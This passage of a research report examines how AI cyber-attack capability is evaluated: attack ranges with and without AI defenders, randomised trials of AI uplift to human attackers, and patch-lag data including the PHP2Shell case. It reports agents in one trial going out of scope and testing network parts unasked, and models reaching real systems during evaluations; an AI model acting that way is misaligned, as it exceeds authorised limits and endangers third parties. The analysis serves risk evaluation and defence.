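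There were 20 runs, one for each combination of the five groups, two defenders and two networks. The attackers compromised the enterprise network in all 10 of its runs, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. All 10 runs on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Neither the group nor the defender changed the outcome on either network.

The study doesn't really show that active defence protected the military network, because it had no undefended runs to compare with. The same defenders lost all 10 runs on the enterprise network and none of the 10 on the military network.

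Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests that the network's layout may have provided much of the defense. In those tests, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take over an enterprise range completely, and about 48 hours in total for a military-grade one. If the military network in the new study was similar, an attacker with five and a half hours might have run out of time even without a defender. The team argues that longer sessions would have changed nothing, because the attackers had no new approaches left and were scanning the same systems over and over. That may be right, but stuck models sometimes recover, as the occasional complete runs on The Last Ones show, and the new study required less than a complete takeover to count as a compromise.

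The earlier experiments did include undefended runs, and adding an AI defender cut the attackers' success by anywhere from 0 to 55%. With so wide a range, an evaluator can't adjust the score from an undefended range by some standard amount. A further limitation is that the researchers were testing their own software, and one of the defenders was their own product. Even so, the enterprise result casts some doubt on the idea that the lack of a responder explains most of the success on AISI's ranges. The responder in that test had a head start and still lost all ten times to a model that never finished The Last Ones in AISI's April results.

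### Real products instead of a simulated company

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses real products as targets, which avoids the problem of whether an invented company resembles a real one. For each challenge, Irregular gives the model a verifiable security objective and leaves it to work out the method. Some challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, while others let it use a known one, provided the flaw can be exploited in a realistic configuration.

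During testing, GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a widely used open-source database and turned it into a working exploit. The flaw was present in several release lines, including the latest version at the time, so every organisation running one of those versions was exposed to some degree, however good its security team. This makes the result easier to connect to the outside world than a result on Zero Energy, a network that no one outside AISI has. However, an attacker would still need to be able to reach the database server over a network, and the test does not cover what happens after the break-in.

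Irregular tests the rest of the operation separately. Its *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes. The benchmark therefore uses complete scenarios, each with a map of the possible steps and their requirements. GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

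Neither of Irregular's tests combines real flaws with a long operation, as a range does. To assess an ordinary company, an evaluator would need elements of both tests, along with facts about which products such companies use.

### Do weak ranges stop separating models?

The usual argument against testing on weak targets is that good models soon beat all of them, after which their scores no longer show which model is better. AISI made this argument in April, saying that environments without defences would no longer be hard enough to distinguish the most capable models or to follow trends. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise warned that passive ranges might soon reach that point, and called for active defenders.

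AISI uses its short tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also completed the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon, which is partly why it keeps the limit.

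The gap between two models can vary widely from test to test. On Irregular's short network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but on FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The argument is right about short tasks but weaker for The Last Ones, where the best score in AISI's May post was 6 out of 10. AISI's prediction that models would outgrow the range was reasonable given the pace of improvement, but at the time the range could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

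Hardening doesn't solve the problem for long, either. The two Astra models succeeded in every attempt on Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, so the range clearly separated Sol from the Astra models but could not separate the Astra models from each other by success rate. AISI spent five months building the range, and the Astra models used up most of its headroom the first time AISI tested them. When every earlier model fails a range and every later model passes it, the results show when models became able to complete it but little else about them.

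The Astra models still differed in cost and time. The median cost of a successful run fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell by slightly more. Evaluators can also measure both on a weak range after every model can beat it. For weak targets, cost and time may be more useful than the success rate, because the main worry about small firms is that attacks on them will become cheap enough to carry out in bulk. If one model takes over a badly defended network for $100 and its successor does it for $2, the success rate hasn't changed, but the number of firms worth attacking may have grown a lot.

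Evaluators could also make a weak range harder without strengthening the network by counting the alerts that a model sets off. Even GPT-6 Astra succeeded only about half the time on Irregular's evasion tasks, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement. A neglected network with one working alarm might distinguish between models better than an elaborate network without alarms.

Weak ranges are still worth running after the most capable models saturate them, although saturation makes them a poor way to rank those models. If a model beats a weak range every time, that shows networks of that kind are vulnerable to it.

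### From a hardened range to a neglected network

The other argument for testing only on hardened ranges is that weak ranges are redundant, because a model that can get through a network experts spent months securing can surely get through a neglected one.

This argument has some merit, because a neglected network generally offers more ways in, and an attacker needs only one. The research skills that the Astra models showed on Zero Energy are rarer than the ability to exploit a flaw that has been widely known for years. Capable models do take easy routes when they find them. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Those incidents are not a fair sample, because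 failed attempts did not make the news, but they do show that the models had no trouble with simple weaknesses on systems that were not built for a test.

The ranges lack cloud services, but a separate AISI project tested a model on a cloud system. AISI found that the model could discover a five-step weakness for less than £150 in tokens. The weakness let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI compared the skills involved to those it tests on its ranges. This makes it plausible that those skills transfer to the cloud, but one weakness in one system can't show how often they would.

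Still, a neglected network may differ from Zero Energy in kind as well as in difficulty. One team designed Zero Energy over a few months, and its parts fit together. A small firm's network may consist of an old server that only one former employee understood, some consumer equipment, and several online services that nobody has connected properly. Much of it may be badly documented or broken. A model very good at reasoning about a well-built Windows network could waste its budget on a machine that behaves strangely for no good reason. A small firm that does nearly everything through online services might have no central Windows system to take over, so skill at attacking one would be largely irrelevant.

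Specialists also find it hard to predict what a model will struggle with. Irregular's difficulty ratings were an unreliable guide, and on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers before it reached the industrial equipment. The claim that Zero Energy is harder than a typical small firm is therefore a guess, though probably a good one for most small firms with similar Windows networks.

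The argument fails more clearly when a model does not pass. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy and 94% on Irregular's short network-attack tasks. Those tasks are much simpler than attacking a real company, but the gap is still large. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on the hardened range could have reported only its failure, and might have presented that as good news.

Attackers are already using AI, without models that can beat Zero Energy. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed much of the rise to widely available attack software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". AI gave these attacks speed, scale and persistence,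 and they apparently needed no original research. A test suite made up entirely of hardened networks would have measured a different ability from the one attackers were using, so models could have kept failing the tests while attacks increased.

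## Controlled trials of how much AI helps human attackers

A range score describes what a model can do on its own, so it doesn't measure uplift. Risk reports sometimes conflate the two. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses capture-the-flag challenges as its core method for judging "uplift" risk, although a model's score can't show how an unaided person would have done.

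Measuring how much AI helps attackers requires a comparison group without AI. If novices with AI break into a test machine 60% of the time, they might have succeeded 55% of the time without it, or only 5%. Random assignment also matters, because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more enthusiastic than people who don't.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of how much AI helps people in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. AI is now so common in everyday work that researchers struggle to define a group "without AI" and to keep AI out of it. Models can also change partway through a study. The median study in the sample had 110 participants, enough to detect a large effect but often not a modest one.

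### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Some were novices and others were "technical" participants, a few of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Only half had AI, through chatbots running OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

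On the easiest of the three attack chains, novices gained 18 percentage points from using AI and technical participants gained 5, while nearly everyone failed the two harder chains with or without it. Percentage points differ from relative change. From a starting rate of 50%, for example, a gain of 18 points would bring novices to 68%, while an 18% relative rise would bring them to 59%. In a biology trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of only about 12 points but more than triple the starting rate.

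Most of the whole-chain results were not statistically significant, so chance could explain the gaps, but AI may still have made a difference. With about 78 people in each group and a success rate of around 30%, chance alone would often produce gaps of 10 points or more. Results for novices are even less certain because they were only part of each group. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect that would matter a great deal to victims.

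The speed results are weaker still. Among participants who finished a challenge, technical participants were 1.4 times faster with AI and novices were 2.2 times faster, but neither speedup was statistically significant. Because these figures leave out people who didn't finish, the groups with and without AI are no longer strictly comparable. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slow times would raise the AI group's average time and hide part of the benefit.

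Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. It therefore recommends that AI developers focus on not enabling new would-be attackers.

Safeguards also hindered the participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested chatbots as ordinary customers use them, with refusals in place. Someone using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

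### The same challenges, with agents

RAND's follow-up, published in June 2026, replaced the chatbots with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent runs commands itself and reacts to the results, whereas participants using a chatbot had to understand its advice, carry it out and report what happened.

The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND's researchers gave the agents plain instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and intervened only when a process hung. In the first trial, almost none of the novices or technical participants completed the harder challenges, even with up to eight hours and a chatbot's help.

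RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete these tasks. It inferred this from how little skill the instructions required. The follow-up compared agents with the earlier participants and had no new control group, so it didn't test novices using the agents. The inference goes only slightly beyond the evidence, although a researcher can probably tell a hung process from a slow one more easily than a beginner can, and RAND accepts that some non-technical people would still find the installation daunting.

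If novices can do what RAND's researchers did, uplift on the harder chains rose from almost nothing to nearly the maximum within months, against the same targets. The near-zero result from the first trial reflected what 2025 chatbots could do. Something similar has happened in biology. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given novices wrong advice where 2026 models were more likely to be right.

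RAND also thinks it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. In at least one reported case, an inexperienced attacker breached 14 companies and left most of the work to AI agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*). This case has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many companies the same person would have breached with older tools.

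RAND wants future tests to include active defenders, partly because of saturation in passive tests. Another reason is that AI may also be helping defenders, so a test without them could overstate the change in real break-ins. RAND warns that tests with active defenders are much more expensive and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. An evaluator would have to decide which defenders to imitate, since results would be very different with a bank's security team than with a small firm's part-time contractor.

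### Other trials

In 2024, when models were far weaker, Meta asked 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security, to spend an hour on a hacking challenge without AI and then an hour on a similar one with Llama 3 405B (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with AI and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was significant. Some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice, because everyone worked without AI first. Some participants were also short of time in the second hour, which would have lowered the AI's measured benefit.

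A trial from November 2026, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find an organisation's security weaknesses. They matched them into 20 pairs by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model. The other worked without any language model. Each person had eight hours on an identical copy of a test network, in which a firewall separated an internet-facing zone from three internal ones.

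All 40 participants broke into the outer zone. With AI, 13 of 20 then found weaknesses in the internal systems, compared with 3 of 20 without it, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The AI-assisted group found an average of 15.3 valid weaknesses each, compared with 5.6 for the other group. The AI user outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest individual score went to someone working without AI. The AI cost about 5% of each participant's fee, or roughly $7 or $8.

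Yu and colleagues also had the same agent attack the network once without a human. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person with AI, but never got into the internal zones. An evaluator who tested only the agent would have concluded that the model couldn't reach those zones, yet 13 people got into them with its help. Some of them succeeded because they overruled the agent. One told it to keep looking after it had concluded there was nothing left to try, and it found a way in.

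The Yu and RAND trials differ in too many ways to tell why their effects were so different. Yu and colleagues' participants were experienced and had an agent. The team also chose a model that would help with authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions, whereas RAND's participants often ran into refusals.

Contests provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of 958 human-only teams. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the AI-assisted ones may have been more skilled or motivated to begin with. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied another live contest, but it compared participants who had an AI assistant with autonomous agents and had no unaided group.

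| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 62 Meta employees | Same people, without AI and then with it | Novices completed 22% more phases, experts 6% fewer; not significant |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Random groups, chatbots or no AI | Gains of 18 and 5 points on the easiest chain; chain results mostly not significant |
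| Yu and colleagues | 40 experienced testers | Random within matched pairs, agent or no AI | 13 of 20 against 3 of 20 reached internal systems |
| Help Net Security | 1,078 contest teams | Not random | 73% against 46% solved at least one challenge |

### Does a high baseline leave little room for uplift?

One objection to testing on weak targets is that attackers already breach them without AI, so any uplift must be small. If unaided attackers succeed 90% of the time, AI can raise their success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

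Every unaided participant broke into the outer zone of Yu and colleagues' network, so AI could not improve the success rate there, and a trial that ended at that point would have shown no uplift. But for the same people, attacking the same network on the same day, the gain was 50 points when the test counted access to internal systems. The objection treats a break-in as a single event, but a target can be easy to enter and still difficult to get much out of. Most of the damage to a victim may come from losing the internal network rather than one web server.

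AI helped mainly with getting inside. Among participants who got inside, those with AI found weaknesses on an average of 7.8 systems across the whole network, compared with 8.0 for those without it. Of the 13 who got inside with AI, 12 went in the same way, so a single fix might have stopped most of them.

The baseline also depends on who is attacking. An 18-point gain on RAND's easiest chain was possible only because at least 18% of unaided novices failed it. A server that an experienced tester breaks into every time may keep out most beginners, and if AI brings in more beginners, the relevant baseline is theirs. RAND's novices gained most at the start of a chain, while Yu and colleagues' testers gained nothing at the start and a lot later on. In both trials, AI seems to have helped people where they would otherwise have got stuck.

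The objection still partly applies to the weakest organisations. Yu and colleagues tested a network that was not neglected, with an internal firewall and a filter protecting its web applications. In a small firm where every machine can reach every other, an experienced attacker may have access to everything after the first break-in, which would leave little for AI to add to the chance of success. The trial disproves the claim that a high baseline at the point of entry must mean low uplift, but it does not show that uplift against badly defended firms is large.

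### Difficult tasks and well-defended targets

None of these studies breaks down its results by how well the target was defended. RAND ranked its chains by difficulty, and Yu and colleagues used a single network.

The difficulty of an attack is a poor measure of how well the target is defended. Nearly everyone failed RAND's harder chains, even though nobody was defending the machines, because the chains required so much knowledge and so many steps. Conversely, an attacker may easily get into a company with good monitoring and up-to-date software if one employee reuses a password and the attacker has it.

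According to Hack The Box, the training company that organised the contest, AI-assisted teams had their largest advantage on medium-difficulty tasks, where their solve rate was 3.89 times that of human-only teams. This fits the idea that AI helps most at intermediate difficulty, but it doesn't show that moderately defended companies are most at risk, because the difficulty ratings describe puzzles rather than companies' defences.

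To measure the effect of defences, researchers would have to keep the task the same, vary the patching, login checks or monitoring, and test people with and without AI at each level. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference in uplift between two kinds of target takes about four times as many participants as detecting an uplift of the same size. A trial like RAND's would therefore need more than 600 participants. RAND's had 157, which was too few to settle even whether AI gave an uplift.

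### Success per attempt

In a trial, the researchers choose the target and tell every participant to attack it, so the trial measures the success rate per attempt. If AI led real attackers to target twice as many weak firms with the same success rate, breaches would double, but a trial would show no uplift.

RAND's onboarding result is the most relevant to this question. It suggests that AI keeps some people going who would otherwise have given up, so RAND advises security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers. But the participants had signed up for a study and risked nothing by continuing, so their persistence is only a rough guide to how persistent criminals would be.

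Yu and colleagues told all participants which systems were off limits and recorded violations. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI went out of scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The group with AI took 505 out-of-scope actions in total, compared with 8 in the other group, and four people accounted for most of the 505. In some cases the agent found another part of the network and started testing it without being asked.

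## How long known security flaws stay unpatched

The weaknesses behind the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November were not new. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that, according to the agency's annual report, even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that had patches, because the victims had not installed them in time. The damage a model could do to ordinary organisations therefore depends partly on how many known flaws they leave unpatched, and for how long.

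### From disclosure to installation

A software flaw usually becomes public when someone publishes a description of it under a CVE number, an identifier from a shared catalogue. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) compared the date of disclosure with the date of the first recorded fix for flaws that attackers are known to have used. The dates matched for 147 flaws. For another 365, the fix came a median of 13.3 days after disclosure. Open-source projects can take longer. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* cites an analysis of 3,094 flaws in which 26.4% still had no fix 30 days after disclosure.

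Delay can also begin long before disclosure, and measurements that start at disclosure leave that time out. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in the programming language PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, another team used AI to help turn bugs in PHP into working exploits.

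Once a flaw is fixed, the fix still has to reach every product that contains the affected software. A repair to the Linux kernel, for example, reaches an Android phone only after others have added it to their own versions. *Aftershock* (2026) measures the time between the original fix and the downstream patch, which it calls the "post-patch exposure window". During that time, attackers can study the published repair while phone owners have nothing to install. Websites have a similar problem. In *Firefighting PHP2Shell for Agencies at Scale*, Taylor (2026) describes how a web agency with clients spread across many hosting companies has to follow up with each company separately.

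The last step is installation. Someone has to know that the organisation runs the affected software, decide how urgent the fix is, get approval and find a time when the system can go offline. Some systems have no fix to install because their makers no longer support them. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, criticised organisations that keep such systems running to save money.

Few studies cover this whole path. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, for instance, track flaws only until a fix becomes available, and warn that availability does not show whether anyone has installed the fix.

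### Medians, shares and survival curves

The simplest measure of patch lag is the median time to fix, the point by which half of the systems have the patch. It can mislead if researchers calculate it only from the systems that were fixed. Suppose a researcher follows ten machines for 60 days, and six get the fix within ten days while the other four don't get it at all. The median among the fixed machines is at most ten days, but 40% of the machines are still vulnerable on day 60.

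Reporting the share of machines still unpatched after a set time avoids this mistake, and a survival curve shows that share for every day. The curve starts at 100% and falls each time a machine gets the fix. In the example, it would drop to 40% by day ten and then stay flat, because the four unpatched machines remain in the count.

Survival curves can also include machines that researchers stop observing before a flaw is fixed. If a company stops using the scanner on day 20 with a flaw still open, the researcher knows only that the flaw stayed open for at least 20 days. Statisticians call this right-censoring. The calculation counts the flaw as open until day 20 and leaves the machine out after that, instead of treating the flaw as fixed or discarding the machine's data.

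Ignoring censoring can make recent years look better than they were. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that fixes seemed to become available sooner over time, but warned that flaws from 2022 onwards were too recent to show long delays. Its figures also left out flaws that were still unpatched. Its median was 1,335 days for flaws in general, about a hundred times the 13.3 days above. The two studies cover different flaws and can't be measuring quite the same thing, although both describe the result as the time until a patch is available.

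### One curve worked through

The best recent curve comes from Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymised records to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports the main results.

The records cover flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US cyber agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. Each record is an "instance", meaning one flaw on one system, so a flaw on 500 laptops counts as 500 instances. The time a flaw stays unpatched is counted from when CISA adds it to the catalogue.

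| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Share still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Number still open after 28 days | About 80 million | About 184 million |
| Number closed within 28 days | About 216 million | About 343 million |

In 2025, organisations closed nearly 60% more instances of known flaws within four weeks than they had the year before. But the total number of instances grew by 78%, so the share still open after four weeks rose. That share later levelled off at about 9%, or 47 million instances, which Qualys does not expect organisations to close under their current way of working.

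The share of instances still open after 28 days was lower in 2025 than in the first of the four years of data, even though the number of open instances had grown sixfold. In that first year, 31 million of the 68.7 million instances (45%) were still open at that point.

Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that only automation can close the gap. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the figures fit it. Some of the growth in instances could come from Qualys scanning more machines. But according to CISO Platform, the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11 a year earlier, so the workload did increase.

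The days are counted from when CISA lists a flaw, which happens only after somebody has exploited it and may be long after the fix came out. In 2025, organisations patched 63.7 million instances before the listing, and the slower ones had that extra time too. A system still unpatched on day 28 may have had a fix available for months. It is therefore not unusual for a system's newest patches to be ten weeks old, as they are on AISI's Zero Energy range.

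### Nine days or 43?

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a much longer delay than Qualys does. It found that organisations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi puts the median time from detection to closure at 9 days and says it did not change.

Both can be true, because Qualys counts each instance of a flaw separately, whereas Verizon seems to count a flaw as resolved only when an organisation has fixed it everywhere. A company that patches 90 of its 100 servers in the first week and the last one on day 43 has a median of under a week by the first method and 43 days by the second. The second figure matters more to an attacker, who may need only one unpatched server.

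The 43-day median probably understates how long the typical organisation takes to patch a flaw. If organisations fully resolved only about a quarter of flaws, the median presumably describes that quarter, and most of the others took longer or were never fully fixed.

The rise in the median from 32 to 43 days is less certain than it looks, because sources differ on what the 32 days covered. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reported it as the 2025 edition's median for VPNs and other internet-facing devices, barely half of which had full fixes. The 2026 edition uses 32 days as the earlier figure for KEV flaws as a whole. The two medians may have happened to match. The 2024 edition used another measure, about 55 days to patch half of critical vulnerabilities, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon reveals latest data breach trends in new investigation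 report* (2024).

In a 2015 academic study of the patching of 1,593 vulnerabilities, Nappa and colleagues found a median of 11 days between patch releases and a maximum of 118. Murphy and Stone still cite the study as evidence that many companies neglect patching. It is useful as history, but it predates most of today's automatic updating and cloud services.

### Differences by product, sector and size

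Some products stay exposed much longer than others. Internet-facing devices such as VPN gateways are a particular worry because attackers can reach them directly. The security company Tenable (2025) examined 17 flaws in such devices and found that fixes often lagged by months.

Some weaknesses have no patch because the fault is in how someone set up the system. Verizon found that outside suppliers took about a month to resolve half of the cases of missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication in their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the cases of weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. A count of missing patches would leave out these slower repairs.

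Verizon's summary breaks down by sector how breaches began, but not how fast organisations patched. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 38% of breaches in manufacturing, 34% in education, 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare, compared with 31% overall. Slow patching may explain part of the gap between manufacturing and finance, but these shares also depend on which other ways in attackers had and which breaches came to light.

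There is even less evidence by company size. Among small and medium-sized ransomware victims, 29% had unpatched flaws in edge devices, according to a Verizon passage quoted in the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*. That figure covers only firms that attackers had already hit, so it doesn't show how many small firms have such flaws. Surveys cover patching policies rather than unpatched flaws. In one UK government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

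### How soon attackers use a flaw

Slow patching does the most harm when attackers exploit flaws before defenders install the fixes. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for evidence of exploitation in public catalogues, sensor data and online posts. When the evidence appeared after a flaw was disclosed, the median delay was 298 days. For 69 flaws, the evidence appeared a median of 4.3 days before disclosure.

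The median of 298 days should not reassure a defender who takes 43 days to patch, because most of the exploitation dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw. The attacks began no later than that date and possibly much earlier. Only 875 of the 3,756 dates came from a first-hand observation, mainly by honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attacks). Old flaws that entered a catalogue years after disclosure also raise the median.

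Other methods give far shorter times. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a Mandiant study of 138 flaws disclosed and exploited in 2023, which found an average of five days. That sample is biased in the opposite direction, toward short times, because it excludes flaws disclosed in 2023 but first exploited in a later year. Defenders can't rely on either number as a deadline.

| Source and measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
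|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, full resolution | Not defined in the executive summary | Organisation has fully fixed the flaw | Median 43 days |
| Abbasi, share open | CISA lists the flaw | One instance closed | 35% open after 28 days |
| Abbasi, time to closure | Detection | One instance closed | Median 9 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, fix available | Public disclosure | First recorded fix, where later | Median 13.3 days |
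| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, exploitation | Public disclosure | First evidence of exploitation, where later | Median 298 days |

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also compared the dates of fixes and evidence of exploitation, which they could put in order for 366 flaws. The fix came first for 307 of them. For the other 59, the evidence of exploitation came first, and the fix followed a median of 7.6 days later. The researchers are cautious about treating this as strong evidence that attackers mostly exploit flaws that users have neglected to patch, because a fix that predates a catalogue listing may still have come after the first attack. Patch dates were also missing for 84% of the flaws in the study.

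Exploitation dates are easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of the measurement, one data collector recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40% of the dates. Correcting this cut the median delay between exploitation and fix from 39.5 days to 10.6, and further corrections reduced it to 7.6.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Two critical flaws in PHP, which became known as PHP2Shell, gave an unusually public test of how fast attackers and defenders move, because PHP runs on some 70% of websites. The security company Calif had built working exploits and told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language.

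News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the PHP team released fixes the next day (Deniz, 2026, *php2shell*). The first attempts to exploit the flaws dated from 17 October, four days before the fixes (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), so somebody had apparently found out about them before the leak.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the next day. However, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any attempt succeed. The vice-president of the German agency said it had expected attackers to move much faster.

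Successful attacks followed, at least on decoys. Deniz describes a researcher breaking into a contest server after roughly 19 hours. The server had deliberately been left unpatched and held $2,000 in Bitcoin as a prize. In the second week, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria noted evidence of exploitation in honeypots but had seen no breaches, and he thought none of the public exploits worked. The headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* is consistent with his account. The exception is Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Its headline described the exploit as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

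By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins doesn't settle the question. Sites may have escaped because they updated quickly, because filters blocked the attempts, or because the flaws were so hard to exploit. That difficulty probably matters most for the sites that didn't update, and it is also the protection least likely to last. One security startup told reporters that it had built a working exploit in less than a day. If AI models make that skill common, sites that update slowly will lose the protection they seem to have had in October.

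The speed of site updates is harder to establish than the speed of attackers. Deniz's team secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours, which it credits to automated upgrades and an existing inventory of which server ran which version. A firm without such an inventory would have been much slower. The episode was also far from typical, since the official advice was to take websites down until the patch arrived. Few flaws get that much attention, so we could learn little about ordinary patching even from a precise figure for PHP.

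There seems to be no agreed figure for the share of all sites that updated in the first days. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* tracks patching by recording the PHP version that internet-facing services report. It counts a service as patched when a scan first shows a fixed version where an earlier scan showed an affected one, so the exact time of the upgrade between those scans is unknown.

Counts of vulnerable services based on version numbers can be too high or too low. PHP's official fixed releases cover version 8.2 and later. For 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, the PHP team published only source-code changes, which a hosting company could build into its own copy. A site fixed this way may still report an old version number and be counted as vulnerable. A vulnerable service that hides its version may be missed. Censys's own article *Censys takes census of the Internet like no one else* (Lake, 2026)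 explains why counts of affected services differ between sources.

### Who and what the data miss

The organisations in Qualys's records have a scanner that lists their missing patches. Many trailing-edge organisations presumably don't, so the 35% still open after 28 days is probably too low for them. But a firm with five laptops that update automatically may patch faster than a multinational with an approval process.

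Counting instances also gives large organisations most of the weight. A company with 100,000 machines contributes as much to the curve as 10,000 firms with ten machines each. The 9% tail could mean that almost every organisation has a few forgotten machines, or that a small group patches almost nothing. The published percentages do not show which, though the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker.

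Measured patching times also depend on which flaws are studied. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out that CISA's catalogue reflects the needs of US federal agencies. Listing a flaw also warns organisations to patch it, so unlisted flaws probably stay unpatched longer, although many are less useful to an attacker.

Internet scans include organisations that have never bought a security product, so they are a useful check on data from security vendors' customers. But they cover only systems exposed to the internet. PHP also runs inside routers, storage devices and other equipment, much of it on internal networks. Sanabria considered those devices low risk as long as untrusted networks could not reach them, but an intruder already inside the internal network may be able to reach them.

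An unpatched system is not always exploitable. The flaw may be in a feature that is switched off, or another defence may block the attack. *Aftershock* criticises earlier work on patch delays for not settling whether unpatched systems could be exploited, and measures only 17 flaws that its researchers had exploited on Android. Its results therefore better reflect real exposure, but the sample is small and limited to flaws that one team could exploit. Better AI models could presumably exploit more of the flaws left out.

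The patching figures are for 2025, before the surge in AI-discovered flaws. Horne said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But each fix adds work for whoever has to install it, and in 2025 the number of open flaws was already growing even though organisations were closing more than ever.

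## How well small businesses are defended and how often they are breached

Patching records mostly miss firms without a vulnerability scanner, but surveys can reach them. The UK government publishes such a survey every year. The latest is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

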